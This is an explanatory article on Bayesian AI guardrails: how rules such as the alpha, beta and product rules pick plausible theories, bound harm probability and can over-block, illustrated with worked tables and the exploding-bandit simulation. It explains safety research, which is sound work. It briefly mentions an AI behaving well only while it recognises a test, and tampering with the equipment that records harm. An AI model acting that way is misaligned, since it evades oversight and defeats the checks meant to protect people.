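# Which hypotheses should an AI safety guardrail treat as plausible?

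## The guardrail and the hypotheses it weighs

An AI guardrail is software that checks what an AI system is about to output or do, and blocks it when the risk looks too high. A Bayesian guardrail runs this check over many rival hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability that reflects how well it fits past observations. Under some of these hypotheses an action may be harmless, and under others a disaster. The most cautious designs reject the action if any sufficiently probable hypothesis predicts harm, so their behaviour depends heavily on what "sufficiently probable" means. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has developed the idea with collaborators since 2024. The main theoretical treatment comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

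Developers usually look for danger by testing a system before release. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such tests as spot checks. Finding bad behaviour is informative, but a clean result proves little, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and an AI system that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. Testers also can't check every possible pair of query and answer. A guardrail tackles a smaller problem by running alongside the system and estimating how likely a particular action is to cause harm in a particular context.

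### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's file servers. An agent is a system that can take actions rather than only answer questions, and this one proposes deleting an old folder to free up space. The guardrail has a set of theories, or hypotheses, about the servers. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of how observations and harm arise. For the proposed action in its context, each theory gives a harm probability, which is the probability of harm if the agent goes ahead. A rule then combines these probabilities into a single number. If that number exceeds the harm threshold, C, the guardrail rejects the action and the agent has to pick another. In simulations by Bengio and colleagues, an agent with no permitted action left had to stop.

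The calculation represents harm as a variable, H, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Although H has only two values, the probability that H = 1 can depend on anything a theory describes. In the simplest setting, a theory gives a probability for each state of the world that could follow the action, and a separate function gives the probability that each state is harmful. Multiplying the two probabilities for each state and adding the results gives the harm probability.

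Two theories can therefore disagree about the same action for different reasons. One may predict that deleting the folder will break the payroll run while the other predicts that nothing will happen. Or both may predict late salaries but differ on whether late salaries count as harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that somebody has specified harm, possibly only in ordinary language, and they let theories differ in how they interpret that specification. The developer does not have to write a formal safety rule, but the guardrail does need data that carry some information about harm. They leave building such a data source to future work.

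### How data change the probabilities

Before any data come in, every theory has a prior, its starting probability. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay of February 2024, suggests writing theories as computer programs and favouring the short ones: a program L bits long gets a prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus L, so ten extra bits cost a theory a factor of about a thousand. Once there are data, each theory also has a likelihood, the probability it gave to the observations that actually came in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the theory's probability after the data:

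P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) ÷ [the sum of P(τ′) × P(D | τ′) over all theories τ′]

Here τ (tau) is a theory, D is the data, P(τ) is the prior, and P(D | τ) is the likelihood. The division only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

To illustrate the rule, suppose there are three theories about the folder. Under "disused", nothing reads the folder any more. Under "monthly", a payroll job reads it on one day in every thirty, but nobody knows which day. Under "busy", some program reads it on about half of all days, at random. The access log records no reads in the past ten days.

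| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of ten days without a read | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability of deleting the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disused | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| Monthly | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Busy | 0.1 | 1/1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

Ten days without a read nearly rule out "busy". They barely count against "monthly", because a quiet stretch of that length was the likelier outcome under that theory. Data separate theories only to the extent that the theories predict different data, and a dangerous theory can go on fitting for a long time if it predicts nothing unusual until the harm occurs. A single read on the eleventh day would reduce the probability of "disused" to zero, because a read is impossible under that theory, and would raise the probability of "monthly" above 0.99.

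A theory with a prior of zero can never recover in this way, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. The guarantees that Bengio and colleagues derive therefore assume realizability, which means that the true theory, the one that generates the data, is among those considered and has a prior above zero. It is not known which theory that is.

### The committee

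The table gives three very different harm probabilities for one action, but the guardrail has to reach one verdict. Bengio and colleagues explain the choice by imagining a committee of wise humans. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Each member states the probability of harm if the action goes ahead.

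The committee could average the answers, giving each member equal weight. That works well enough when most members agree with the one who is right. But suppose nineteen of twenty members put the risk at 1% and the remaining member puts it at 80%. The average is just under 5%, so with C at 10% the action passes. If the dissenter is right, the committee has approved an action with an 80% chance of harm.

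The committee could instead go by its most worried member. Whoever is right is also on the committee, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one. If the highest estimate is below C, the true probability of harm is also below C, and nobody has to work out who is right.

If each member is equally likely to be right, the 5% average is still the correct estimate of the risk given what the committee knows, and a committee that approved many such actions would see harm in about one case in twenty. But the average does not put an upper limit on the harm probability under the true theory. If the committee enforces such a limit, then in nineteen cases out of twenty the dissenter is wrong and the committee has turned down an action that carried a 1% risk.

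Real theories are not equally credible, so a guardrail weights each theory's harm probability by its posterior. The result is the average harm probability, which statisticians call the posterior predictive. For the folder it is about 0.05, and nearly all of that comes from "monthly". The worst plausible harm probability, which corresponds to the committee's most worried member, is the highest harm probability that any theory in the plausible set assigns. The plausible set consists of the theories the guardrail considers when it looks for the worst case. It needs a boundary because a large enough collection of theories will include one that predicts catastrophe from almost any action. "Busy" has a posterior of about 1 in 8,000, and it is far from obvious whether it belongs in the set.

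The committee's reasoning applies to the guardrail only if the true theory is in the plausible set. Much of the paper's mathematics concerns how far one can rely on this. When observations are independent draws from a source that never changes, and no two theories make identical predictions, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate. An agent's observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed source, because its actions change what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result, that with high probability the posterior of the true theory never falls below a certain fraction of its prior. The exact cut-off rules build on these two results.

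### Two separate dials

A worst-case guardrail has two settings that are easy to confuse. The plausibility cut-off is how probable a theory must be for the guardrail to consider it, and the harm threshold C is how much risk of harm people will tolerate from an action. The folder example shows the effect of changing each one, using a simple minimum posterior probability as the cut-off.

| Minimum posterior | Plausible set | Worst plausible harm probability | Verdict if C = 0.1 | Verdict if C = 0.3 |
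|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Disused | 0.001 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.1 | Disused, monthly | 0.2 | Reject | Pass |
| 0.00001 | All three | 0.9 | Reject | Reject |

A strict setting for one parameter does not make up for a careless setting for the other. With the minimum posterior at 0.5, an operator could lower C to 0.01 and the deletion would still pass, because "monthly" is no longer in the set and the guardrail does not compare its harm probability of 0.2 with C. If "monthly" is the true theory, the strict threshold gives no protection. With all three theories in the set, the guardrail would still block the deletion if the operator raised C from 0.1 to 0.3, because "busy" puts the risk at 0.9.

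C sets how much risk is acceptable, which people can debate as they do safety standards for aircraft or medicines. Choosing the cut-off instead requires a judgement about evidence, and the same number can be strict or lax depending on the priors and on how many theories share the probability.

Bengio's February 2024 essay used a single threshold for both purposes. Its guardrail looks for a theory whose posterior multiplied by its harm probability exceeds the threshold. "Monthly" scores 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the same as a theory with a posterior of 0.05 under which harm is certain. This is simple, but it obscures whether an action passed because it was not dangerous under any credible theory or because the theories under which it was dangerous were improbable.

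### Where the proposal came from

In the same essay, Bengio writes that if an AI could keep track of every plausible hypothesis, there would be "a perfectly safe way to act", which is never to choose an action that any of them predicts will cause major harm. He was worried that ordinary machine learning tends to settle on one explanation that fits the data and ignore others that fit just as well. More data does not always fix this, because even infinite passive observations can be consistent with several models of cause and effect. A system that has picked the wrong one will be confidently wrong when it acts. Bengio also saw that the scheme is most vulnerable when an approximate method misses a plausible hypothesis, because the AI can then be confident that a harmful action is safe. The opposite error, counting an implausible hypothesis as plausible, makes the AI more cautious than necessary.

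Three months later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, made the idea part of a wider programme. Their position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), argued that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees like those engineers provide for critical infrastructure. They use bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The scheme can use a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. The specification should also encode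 society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.

The Bayesian guardrail is one way to implement this scheme. The theories and their posteriors serve as the world model, the harm variable H as the safety specification, and the comparison with C as the verifier. Bengio and colleagues made this connection explicit in a paper released in August 2024 and published in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (Bengio et al., 2025).

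By then Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is building Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without goals of its own. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July on a formal safety case for using it as a guardrail, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI's first use will be to block other systems' actions when the estimated risk of harm crosses a threshold.

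### Too few hypotheses or too many

A simulation by Bengio and colleagues shows why the cut-off is hard to set. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms, choosing one arm per round for up to 25 rounds. Rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible lists to reason about. A reward above a certain limit makes the machine explode, which kills the agent and ends the run. With a narrow plausible set, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. With a very wide one, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Raising C did not help in the wide setting, because the theory in the set that predicted the most danger tended to overestimate it.

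This case was easy because the true list was always among the 1,024, all of them started with equal priors, and a computer could calculate every posterior exactly. A guardrail for an agent with internet access would have none of these advantages. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution, which means rejecting actions that are in fact safe enough, first among the open problems. They note that some simple theories may rate harmless actions as harmful yet stay consistent with any amount of data, so more evidence will not always rule them out. If the plausible set is too small, it can leave out the true theory, and then the ceiling on risk no longer holds. But a set that is too large will include some theory under which nearly everything the agent could do is dangerous, so the guardrail will keep the agent safe only by blocking nearly all its actions.

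## Drawing the line by posterior probability

The folder example used the simplest cut-off, a fixed minimum posterior, which can exclude every theory. If fifty theories share the posterior equally, each has 2%, so a minimum of 5% leaves the plausible set empty and the guardrail has no worst case to compare with C. A better rule judges each theory relative to the others. Michael Cohen, a co-author of the Bayesian guardrail paper, had already developed two such rules with other collaborators, one for a reward-seeking agent that plans for the worst case and the other for a system that learns by imitating a person. The guardrail paper uses one of these rules and adds a new one that has no cut-off to set.

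All of these rules assume exact posteriors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian oracle" that supplies them, and a co-author agreed, when announcing the paper on an online forum, that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. In the same post, the co-author described the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

### Three rules

The beta rule comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. List the theories from most to least probable and add up their posteriors from the top. Stop as soon as the total exceeds a chosen share, β (beta). The theories added so far form the plausible set:

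Beta set = the top k theories, where k is the smallest number for which P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₖ | D) > β

Here τ₁ is the most probable theory, τ₂ the next, and so on. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". Their agent seeks reward, so the worst case for a plan is the theory in the set that predicts the least reward from it. The agent chooses the plan with the best worst case. A guardrail would search the same set for the highest probability of harm. As a rough guide to β, Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to act on a pattern in its environment once its observations make the pattern more than 99% likely to be real.

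Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced the running total with a test that each theory passes or fails. Under this alpha rule, a theory passes if its posterior is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it:

Alpha set = every theory τₙ for which P(τₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)]

They built the rule for a system that imitates a human demonstrator, so its theories are models of how that person behaves. For each action, the system finds the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to the demonstrator choosing it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator to choose. Bengio and colleagues kept the set but used it to find the highest probability of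 harm instead of the lowest probability of each action.

The alpha set is never empty, because the most probable theory's posterior is the whole of its own sum. Further down the list, the posteriors never rise while the sum keeps growing, so once one theory fails the test, every theory below it fails too. The set holds at most 1/α theories, or twenty when α is 0.05, because the nth theory's posterior can't exceed the average of the first n, and so its fraction of the sum is at most 1/n.

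The product rule, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in the guardrail paper, has no such setting. For each theory, multiply the posterior by the harm probability. Find the theory with the largest product, and reject the action if that theory's harm probability is above C:

τ̃ = the theory with the largest P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

Reject if P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D) > C

Here x is the proposed action in its context. The posterior helps decide which theory the guardrail consults, but the value then compared with the threshold C doesn't include it. Bengio's February 2024 essay instead compared the product with a threshold, which is a much more lenient test for the same threshold value.

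### One action and six theories

Suppose a guardrail has six theories about a proposed action and a harm threshold of 0.03. The fourth column shows each theory's posterior as a fraction of the running total. The alpha rule compares this fraction with α.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Fraction of running total | Harm probability | Posterior × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
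| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.294 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.0081 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |

The verdict depends on the rule and on its setting:

| Rule | Theories it consults | Number it compares with C | Verdict at C = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, 0.90 | 1 to 3 | 0.01 | Accept |
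| Beta, 0.98 | 1 to 4 | 0.05 | Reject |
| Alpha, 0.05 | 1 to 3 | 0.01 | Accept |
| Alpha, 0.005 | 1 to 5 | 0.9 | Reject |
| Product | 5 | 0.9 | Reject |
| Average harm probability | All six, weighted | 0.0132 | Accept |

With beta at 0.98, the guardrail rejects the action because of theory 4, but would allow it if the operator raised C to 0.06. With alpha at 0.005 or under the product rule, it rejects the action because of theory 5, and would allow it only if C were at least 0.9. Theory 5 has a posterior below 1% but contributes more than half of the average harm probability.

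Small changes in a cut-off can have large effects. If the operator moves beta from 0.98 to 0.99, the first four theories no longer suffice, because their total is exactly 0.99 and must exceed beta. The plausible set then has to include theory 5, which raises the worst plausible harm probability from 0.05 to 0.9 without any new evidence about the action.

More oddly, the product rule can switch from rejecting an action to accepting it because a theory's harm probability rises. Suppose theory 1, the most probable theory, gave a harm probability of 0.02 instead of 0.001, and the other theories stayed the same. Theory 1's product would rise to 0.012, the largest of the six, so the guardrail would consult theory 1 instead of theory 5. Since 0.02 is below C, it would accept the action. The beta and alpha rules can't behave this way, because harm probabilities don't affect which theories enter their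 sets.

The product rule can also keep a guardrail cautious for a very long time. If the true theory gives a harm probability of exactly zero, its product is zero, and any theory with a positive product ranks above it, however improbable that theory has become.

### What independent data guarantee

The example can't show which of the disagreeing rules to trust. That depends on whether the number a rule compares with C is at least as high as the true harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove upper bounds of this kind for two situations, and the product rule's bound is for the easier one.

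With independent data, the true theory's posterior tends to 1. The proof assumes that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. With probability 1, the true theory then becomes the most probable after some number of observations and remains so.

The proof relies on a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob. The theorem treats the true theory as a random draw from the prior and shows that the posterior then converges on it, except possibly for a group of theories whose combined prior is zero. On a numbered list, a theory with a prior above zero can't belong to that group, so the result holds for it. Once the true theory's posterior is above one half, its rivals share less than one half, so none can outrank it. The argument fails for a continuous range of theories, such as one for every possible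 bias of a coin, because each single theory can then have a prior of zero.

To derive the product rule's guarantee, let P* and h* be the true theory's posterior and harm probability, and let P̃ and h̃ be those of the theory the rule picks.

1. The true theory is now the most probable, so P* ≥ P̃, and therefore P* × h̃ ≥ P̃ × h̃.
2. The rule picked the largest product, so P̃ × h̃ ≥ P* × h*.
3. Together these give P* × h̃ ≥ P* × h*. Dividing both sides by P* leaves h̃ ≥ h*.

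So if the theory that the rule picks has a harm probability below C, the true harm probability is below C as well.

The first line is the weak one, because it holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues give a formula for how fast the true theory gains on a rival. With each observation, the logarithm of the true theory's posterior divided by the rival's grows on average by the relative entropy between the two theories, a standard measure of how differently they predict. Suppose the true theory gives a 1% chance of an error in the server log on any day, a rival gives 2%, and the rival starts out a thousand times as probable. The relative entropy is about 0.003, so the true theory needs around 2,200 days on average to draw level. A designer would have to know which theory is true to do this calculation. The guardrail also has no way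 to detect when it has enough data, because it can't distinguish a false theory that is temporarily ahead from a true one that will stay ahead.

There is another reason to discount this guarantee. Once the true theory becomes and remains the most probable, a guardrail could use that theory alone and get the exact harm probability. The product rule's extra caution could make a difference only before that point, which the theorem doesn't cover. The caution may still help in practice, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

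The condition that no two theories predict the same observations also excludes some important cases. For example, two theories might agree about everything the guardrail will ever observe and disagree only about whether an action counts as harmful, so no amount of data would distinguish them.

### A floor under the true theory

When an agent's actions affect what it observes, the posterior probability of the true theory may not tend to 1. But the alpha rule requires only that this probability is unlikely to fall very far, which is still the case.

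The argument tracks W = 1 ÷ P(τ* | D), the inverse of the posterior probability of the true theory τ*. W is large when the guardrail assigns the true theory a very low probability. W is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value.

In a small example, a coin is fair under the true theory and lands heads 90% of the time under a rival. Each theory has a posterior of 0.5, so W is 2. Averaged over the two theories, the probability of heads is 0.7. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.36, and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, that posterior rises to about 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of the new W is exactly 2.

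The same thing happens in general. Let p*(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by posterior. Bayes' rule gives:

new W = old W × m(z) ÷ p*(z)

The expected new W is the sum of its values after each possible observation z, each multiplied by the chance of that observation, p*(z). The two p*(z) terms cancel, leaving the old W times the sum of m(z) over every observation the true theory allows. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the expected new W is no higher than the old one.

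Bengio and colleagues explain the next step with a stock price. If W were the price of a share, nobody could expect to profit by holding it. Suppose an investor buys at the starting price, which is 1 divided by the true theory's prior, and plans to sell if the price ever reaches a hundred times that. If the chance of this were more than 1 in 100, the investor would on average get back more than the share cost, which is impossible. So the chance is at most 1 in 100. With any small number δ (delta) in place of 1/100, this is an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A rise in W by a factor of 1/δ is a fall in the posterior to δ times the prior, so the result for the guardrail is:

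With probability at least 1 − δ, P(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at every moment

If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that its posterior never drops below 0.001.

Because the inequality holds "at every moment", δ limits the total risk that a guardrail will ever rule out the true hypothesis, even if it checks a million actions. Cohen and Hutter also prove their version of the inequality for every possible way of choosing actions. A guardrail needs this because each time it blocks an action, it changes the data it will see.

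In general nobody can prove a higher floor than this one. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that differ only about the first observation, which is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under the rival. Under both, every later observation is a fair coin flip. If the first observation is 1, the true theory's posterior falls at once to nearly δ times its prior, provided that prior was small. It stays there forever, because no later observation distinguishes the two theories.

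### From the floor to a limit on harm

The floor gives a guarantee for the alpha rule if the designer sets α below δ × P(τ*). Bengio and colleagues prove this in two short propositions, which are combined below.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is at least δ × P(τ*) at every moment.
2. Since α is below δ × P(τ*), the true theory's posterior is above α at every moment.
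3. The combined posterior of the true theory and all the theories ranked above it is at most 1, so α times that sum is at most α.
4. The true theory's posterior is therefore above α times the sum. It passes the alpha test and is in the plausible set.
5. The worst plausible harm probability is the highest in the set, so it is at least as high as the true theory's.

So if a guardrail accepts an action only when its probability of harm is at or below C under every plausible theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never accepts an action whose true probability of harm is above C. This guarantee holds from the start, even if the theories make identical predictions. But C limits only the risk of each action, and the risks add up. An agent that took a hundred actions, each with an independent 3% risk of harm, would have about a 95% chance of causing harm at least once.

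Step 3 relies only on the posterior being above α, so a fixed minimum posterior of α would provide the same guarantee. Comparing each theory's posterior with the running total instead can only add theories to the set this minimum would give. The benefit is that the set always contains at least one theory, even when the posterior is spread over so many that none reaches α.

Cohen and colleagues state the result the other way round: for a given α, the true theory stays in the set for good with probability at least 1 − α/P(τ*).

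| Prior of the true theory | Guaranteed probability of staying in the set, α = 0.05 | Guaranteed probability of staying in the set, α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.917 | 0.992 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

In the six-theory example, acceptance at α = 0.05 comes with a respectable guarantee if the true theory started with a prior of 0.6, but with none if the prior was 0.05 or lower. A zero in the table means that the theorem no longer rules out losing the true theory, though the guardrail may still keep it.

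The same floor on the true theory's posterior gives the beta rule a guarantee. The theories in the beta set together hold more than β of the posterior, so a true theory with a posterior of 1 − β or more must be among them. Setting β at 1 − δ × P(τ*) or higher keeps the true theory in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen and Hutter use this step to prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened before.

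So 1 − β plays the same role in the beta rule as α does in the alpha rule, and the two can be compared by setting β = 1 − α. The alpha rule then never keeps more theories than the beta rule. If the beta rule leaves out a theory, the theories above it hold more than 1 − α of the posterior, so its own posterior is below α. To pass the alpha test against a sum that large, it would need a posterior above α, so the alpha rule leaves it out too. In the example, alpha at 0.05 keeps three theories and beta at 0.95 keeps four, and the fourth is enough to change the decision from acceptance to rejection. Judged only by this guarantee, the alpha rule is better, because it provides the same assurance and never blocks more.

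Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker limit that needs no plausible set. The true theory's product of posterior and harm probability can't exceed the largest product of any theory, and with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior is at least δ × P(τ*). Dividing one by the other gives:

true harm probability ≤ [largest value of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)] ÷ [δ × P(τ*)]

If the true theory's prior was 0.6 and the designer accepts a δ of 0.1, an α of 0.05 is low enough, and the alpha rule gives an upper limit of 0.01 on the true harm probability. The weaker limit is 0.0081 ÷ 0.06, or 0.135, which is well above C. With a δ of 0.01, the weaker limit becomes 1.35, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues point out this defect and recommend using the worst theory in the alpha set instead, though they acknowledge that the alpha set is much harder to approximate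 than the posterior alone.

The weaker limit helps to interpret the single threshold in Bengio's February 2024 essay. If the largest product is at most C × δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most C. A threshold on the product can therefore give a guarantee, but only if the threshold is lower than C by a factor that depends on the prior of the true theory.

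The alpha rule can keep theories with identical predictions in the plausible set, which helps with a problem that more data would not solve. Bengio and colleagues imagine two theories of the harm signal: the true one, in which it reports that harm has occurred, and another in which it reports that the equipment has recorded harm. While the equipment works, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the equipment fails, the data will favour the wrong theory, because the data come from the equipment. But with a small enough α, both theories will probably be in the plausible set while the equipment works. If the true theory counts tampering with the equipment as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

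### How small alpha has to be

The condition that α must be below δ × P(τ*) can require an extremely small α. Suppose the prior follows program length, as Bengio's essay proposed, and the true theory has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ at 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The limit of 1/α on the number of theories in the set is then about 10³², which is too high to matter in practice. The matching β is so close to 1 that standard 64-bit arithmetic would round it to 1.

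A hundred bits is also a very generous assumption, since it is only about a dozen typed characters. If the true theory took a kilobyte to write down, α would have to be below about 10⁻²⁴¹⁰.

To choose α correctly, the designer of the guardrail would have to know the prior of the true theory. The designer can look up the prior of any theory but does not know which theory is true. A lower limit on the true theory's prior would also be enough. For example, a designer who could show that the true theory is at most 100 bits long could safely set α using the prior of a 100-bit theory. But that length limit is a claim about how complicated a complete account of the world is, and it cannot be checked directly against the data the guardrail collects.

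The guarantee is sensitive to small errors in the assumed length of the true theory. If the designer chooses δ = 0.01 and sets α for a true theory of 100 bits, but the true theory is 107 bits long, its prior is 128 times smaller than expected. The ratio α ÷ P(τ*) is then above 1 and the guarantee is void. The guardrail would keep issuing verdicts with no warning that the theorem had stopped applying.

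Widening the prior does not avoid this problem. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Bengio writes that the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior". A prior that covers more theories is more likely to include the true one, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so each theory gets a smaller share on average. The designer then needs a smaller α, which lets in more of the theories that the broad prior added.

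Cohen and colleagues advise setting α "a few orders of magnitude below" the prior of the true model. They accept that programmers probably don't know that model, since programmers who did would have no reason to learn it by imitation, and that its prior will have to be estimated. They say they cannot offer general guidance on how to estimate it, because that depends entirely on the nature of the prior. They count the need to choose α well among the main weaknesses of their results.

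Cohen and colleagues could choose α easily in their own demonstration because the programmers had written out every possible model and could count them. The demonstration simulates a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and an imitator that considers all 531,441 models of a certain form. If these models start with equal priors, the true one has a prior of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Cohen and colleagues set α at 10⁻¹⁴, about eight orders of magnitude lower, so the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about 5 in a billion. In 20 runs, the imitator asked the human for help at an average of 487 of the 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit.

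The extra caution that comes with a very low α has drawbacks. In the imitation paper, the drawback is more questions to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over the system's whole life. The bound grows with the cube of 1/α, so making α ten times smaller raises it a thousandfold. They call this dependence unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. A guardrail with no human to ask rejects more actions instead.

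The most practical suggestion in these papers is to raise the true theory's prior before relying on it. Cohen and colleagues propose letting the demonstrator make the first N decisions, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. Cohen and Hutter suggest the same with a mentor. The mathematics allows this because the betting argument can start at any time. If half of the remaining probability belongs to theories that confidently predict one outcome and half to theories that confidently predict another, a single observation roughly doubles the true theory's share. Ninety such observations would raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 0.001. With δ at 0.01, an α just below 0.00001 would then be low enough.

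How well this works depends on how soon the theories disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe a bad case in which one rival makes a wrong prediction at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so each step removes only one rival and the true theory gains very little. A guardrail could easily face something similar. If a theory agrees with the true one throughout the trial period, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, and the designer still has to estimate the combined probability of all such theories. Many of them will differ from the true theory only about dangerous actions, which a careful mentor avoids, so the trial period produces little evidence for or against them.

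## Why worst-case guardrails block too much

A cut-off low enough to keep the true theory in the plausible set also lets in many false theories, and any one of them can block an action. Bengio and colleagues measured what this costs with their slot-machine simulation, which they call an exploding bandit. (Statisticians call a slot machine with several arms a bandit.)

### The exploding bandit

At the start of each episode, the simulation gives each of the ten arms a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can see, and draws a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a one. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them after each reward. It picks arms at random, but is more likely to pick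 those with higher expected rewards.

The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues set this limit at the average reward of the best arm on a typical machine, roughly 4. An arm that averages 2 exceeds it on about 2% of pulls, one that averages 3 on about 15%, and one that averages 4 on about half. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. This setup imitates cases where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

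The simulation compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of the harm threshold C. Three used the alpha rule, the product rule and the average harm probability, respectively. The fourth, a "cheating" guardrail, had access to the hidden list and served as a benchmark. An episode ended after 25 pulls, or earlier if the machine exploded or the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

| Guardrail | Result |
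|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no deaths at low C, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Average harm probability | No deaths at low C; frequent deaths at higher C, generally with less reward than under the cheating guardrail |
| Alpha rule, α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent deaths; the risks brought more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it |
| Alpha rule, middling α | Close to the averaging guardrail, sometimes better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse |
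| Alpha rule, α near 0 | Almost every action rejected, so few deaths and little reward, even at higher C |
| Product rule | About as cautious as the alpha rule with α near 0 |

Even with the cheating guardrail, many agents died at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each pull and the risks add up. The guardrail allows an arm that averages 2, which has a 2% risk of death per pull, so the total risk over 25 pulls is about 40%. At the full 10% per pull, it would be 93%.

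Working through the first pull explains much of the table. At that point, each of the 1,024 lists has a prior of 1/1,024. The alpha rule's guarantee requires α to be smaller than the true list's prior, and with any α that small, the rule treats all 1,024 lists as plausible. The worst list for an arm has a one wherever the arm has a one, so an arm with three ones might average 3, which is too dangerous at C = 0.1.

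| Guardrail at the first pull, C = 0.1 | Arms it permits | Share of all arms | Chance that it rejects all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all 1,024 lists | Those with at most two ones | 5% | 57% |
| Average harm probability | Those with at most four ones | 38% | 1% |
| Cheating | Those with a true average of at most 2 | 53% | 3% |

At this threshold, an alpha guardrail with any guarantee would end more than half of the episodes before the agent pulled an arm. The machines were rarely too dangerous to play, since the cheating guardrail would stop only 3% of episodes before the first pull. On that pull, the product rule blocks the same episodes as the full worst case, because the posteriors are all equal and the theory with the highest harm probability therefore has the largest product.

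With α at 0.5, by contrast, the plausible set starts with only two of the 1,024 lists, chosen arbitrarily. The true list is almost certainly not one of them, so the guardrail has little basis for deciding which arms to reject.

The averaging guardrail did well here partly because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same equal probabilities that the agent used as its prior. The average harm probability was therefore the correct estimate given the agent's evidence. A real guardrail may not have the right prior. The experiment measures how much a worst-case rule reduces performance when the prior is right, but it doesn't test how much protection the rule adds when the prior is wrong.

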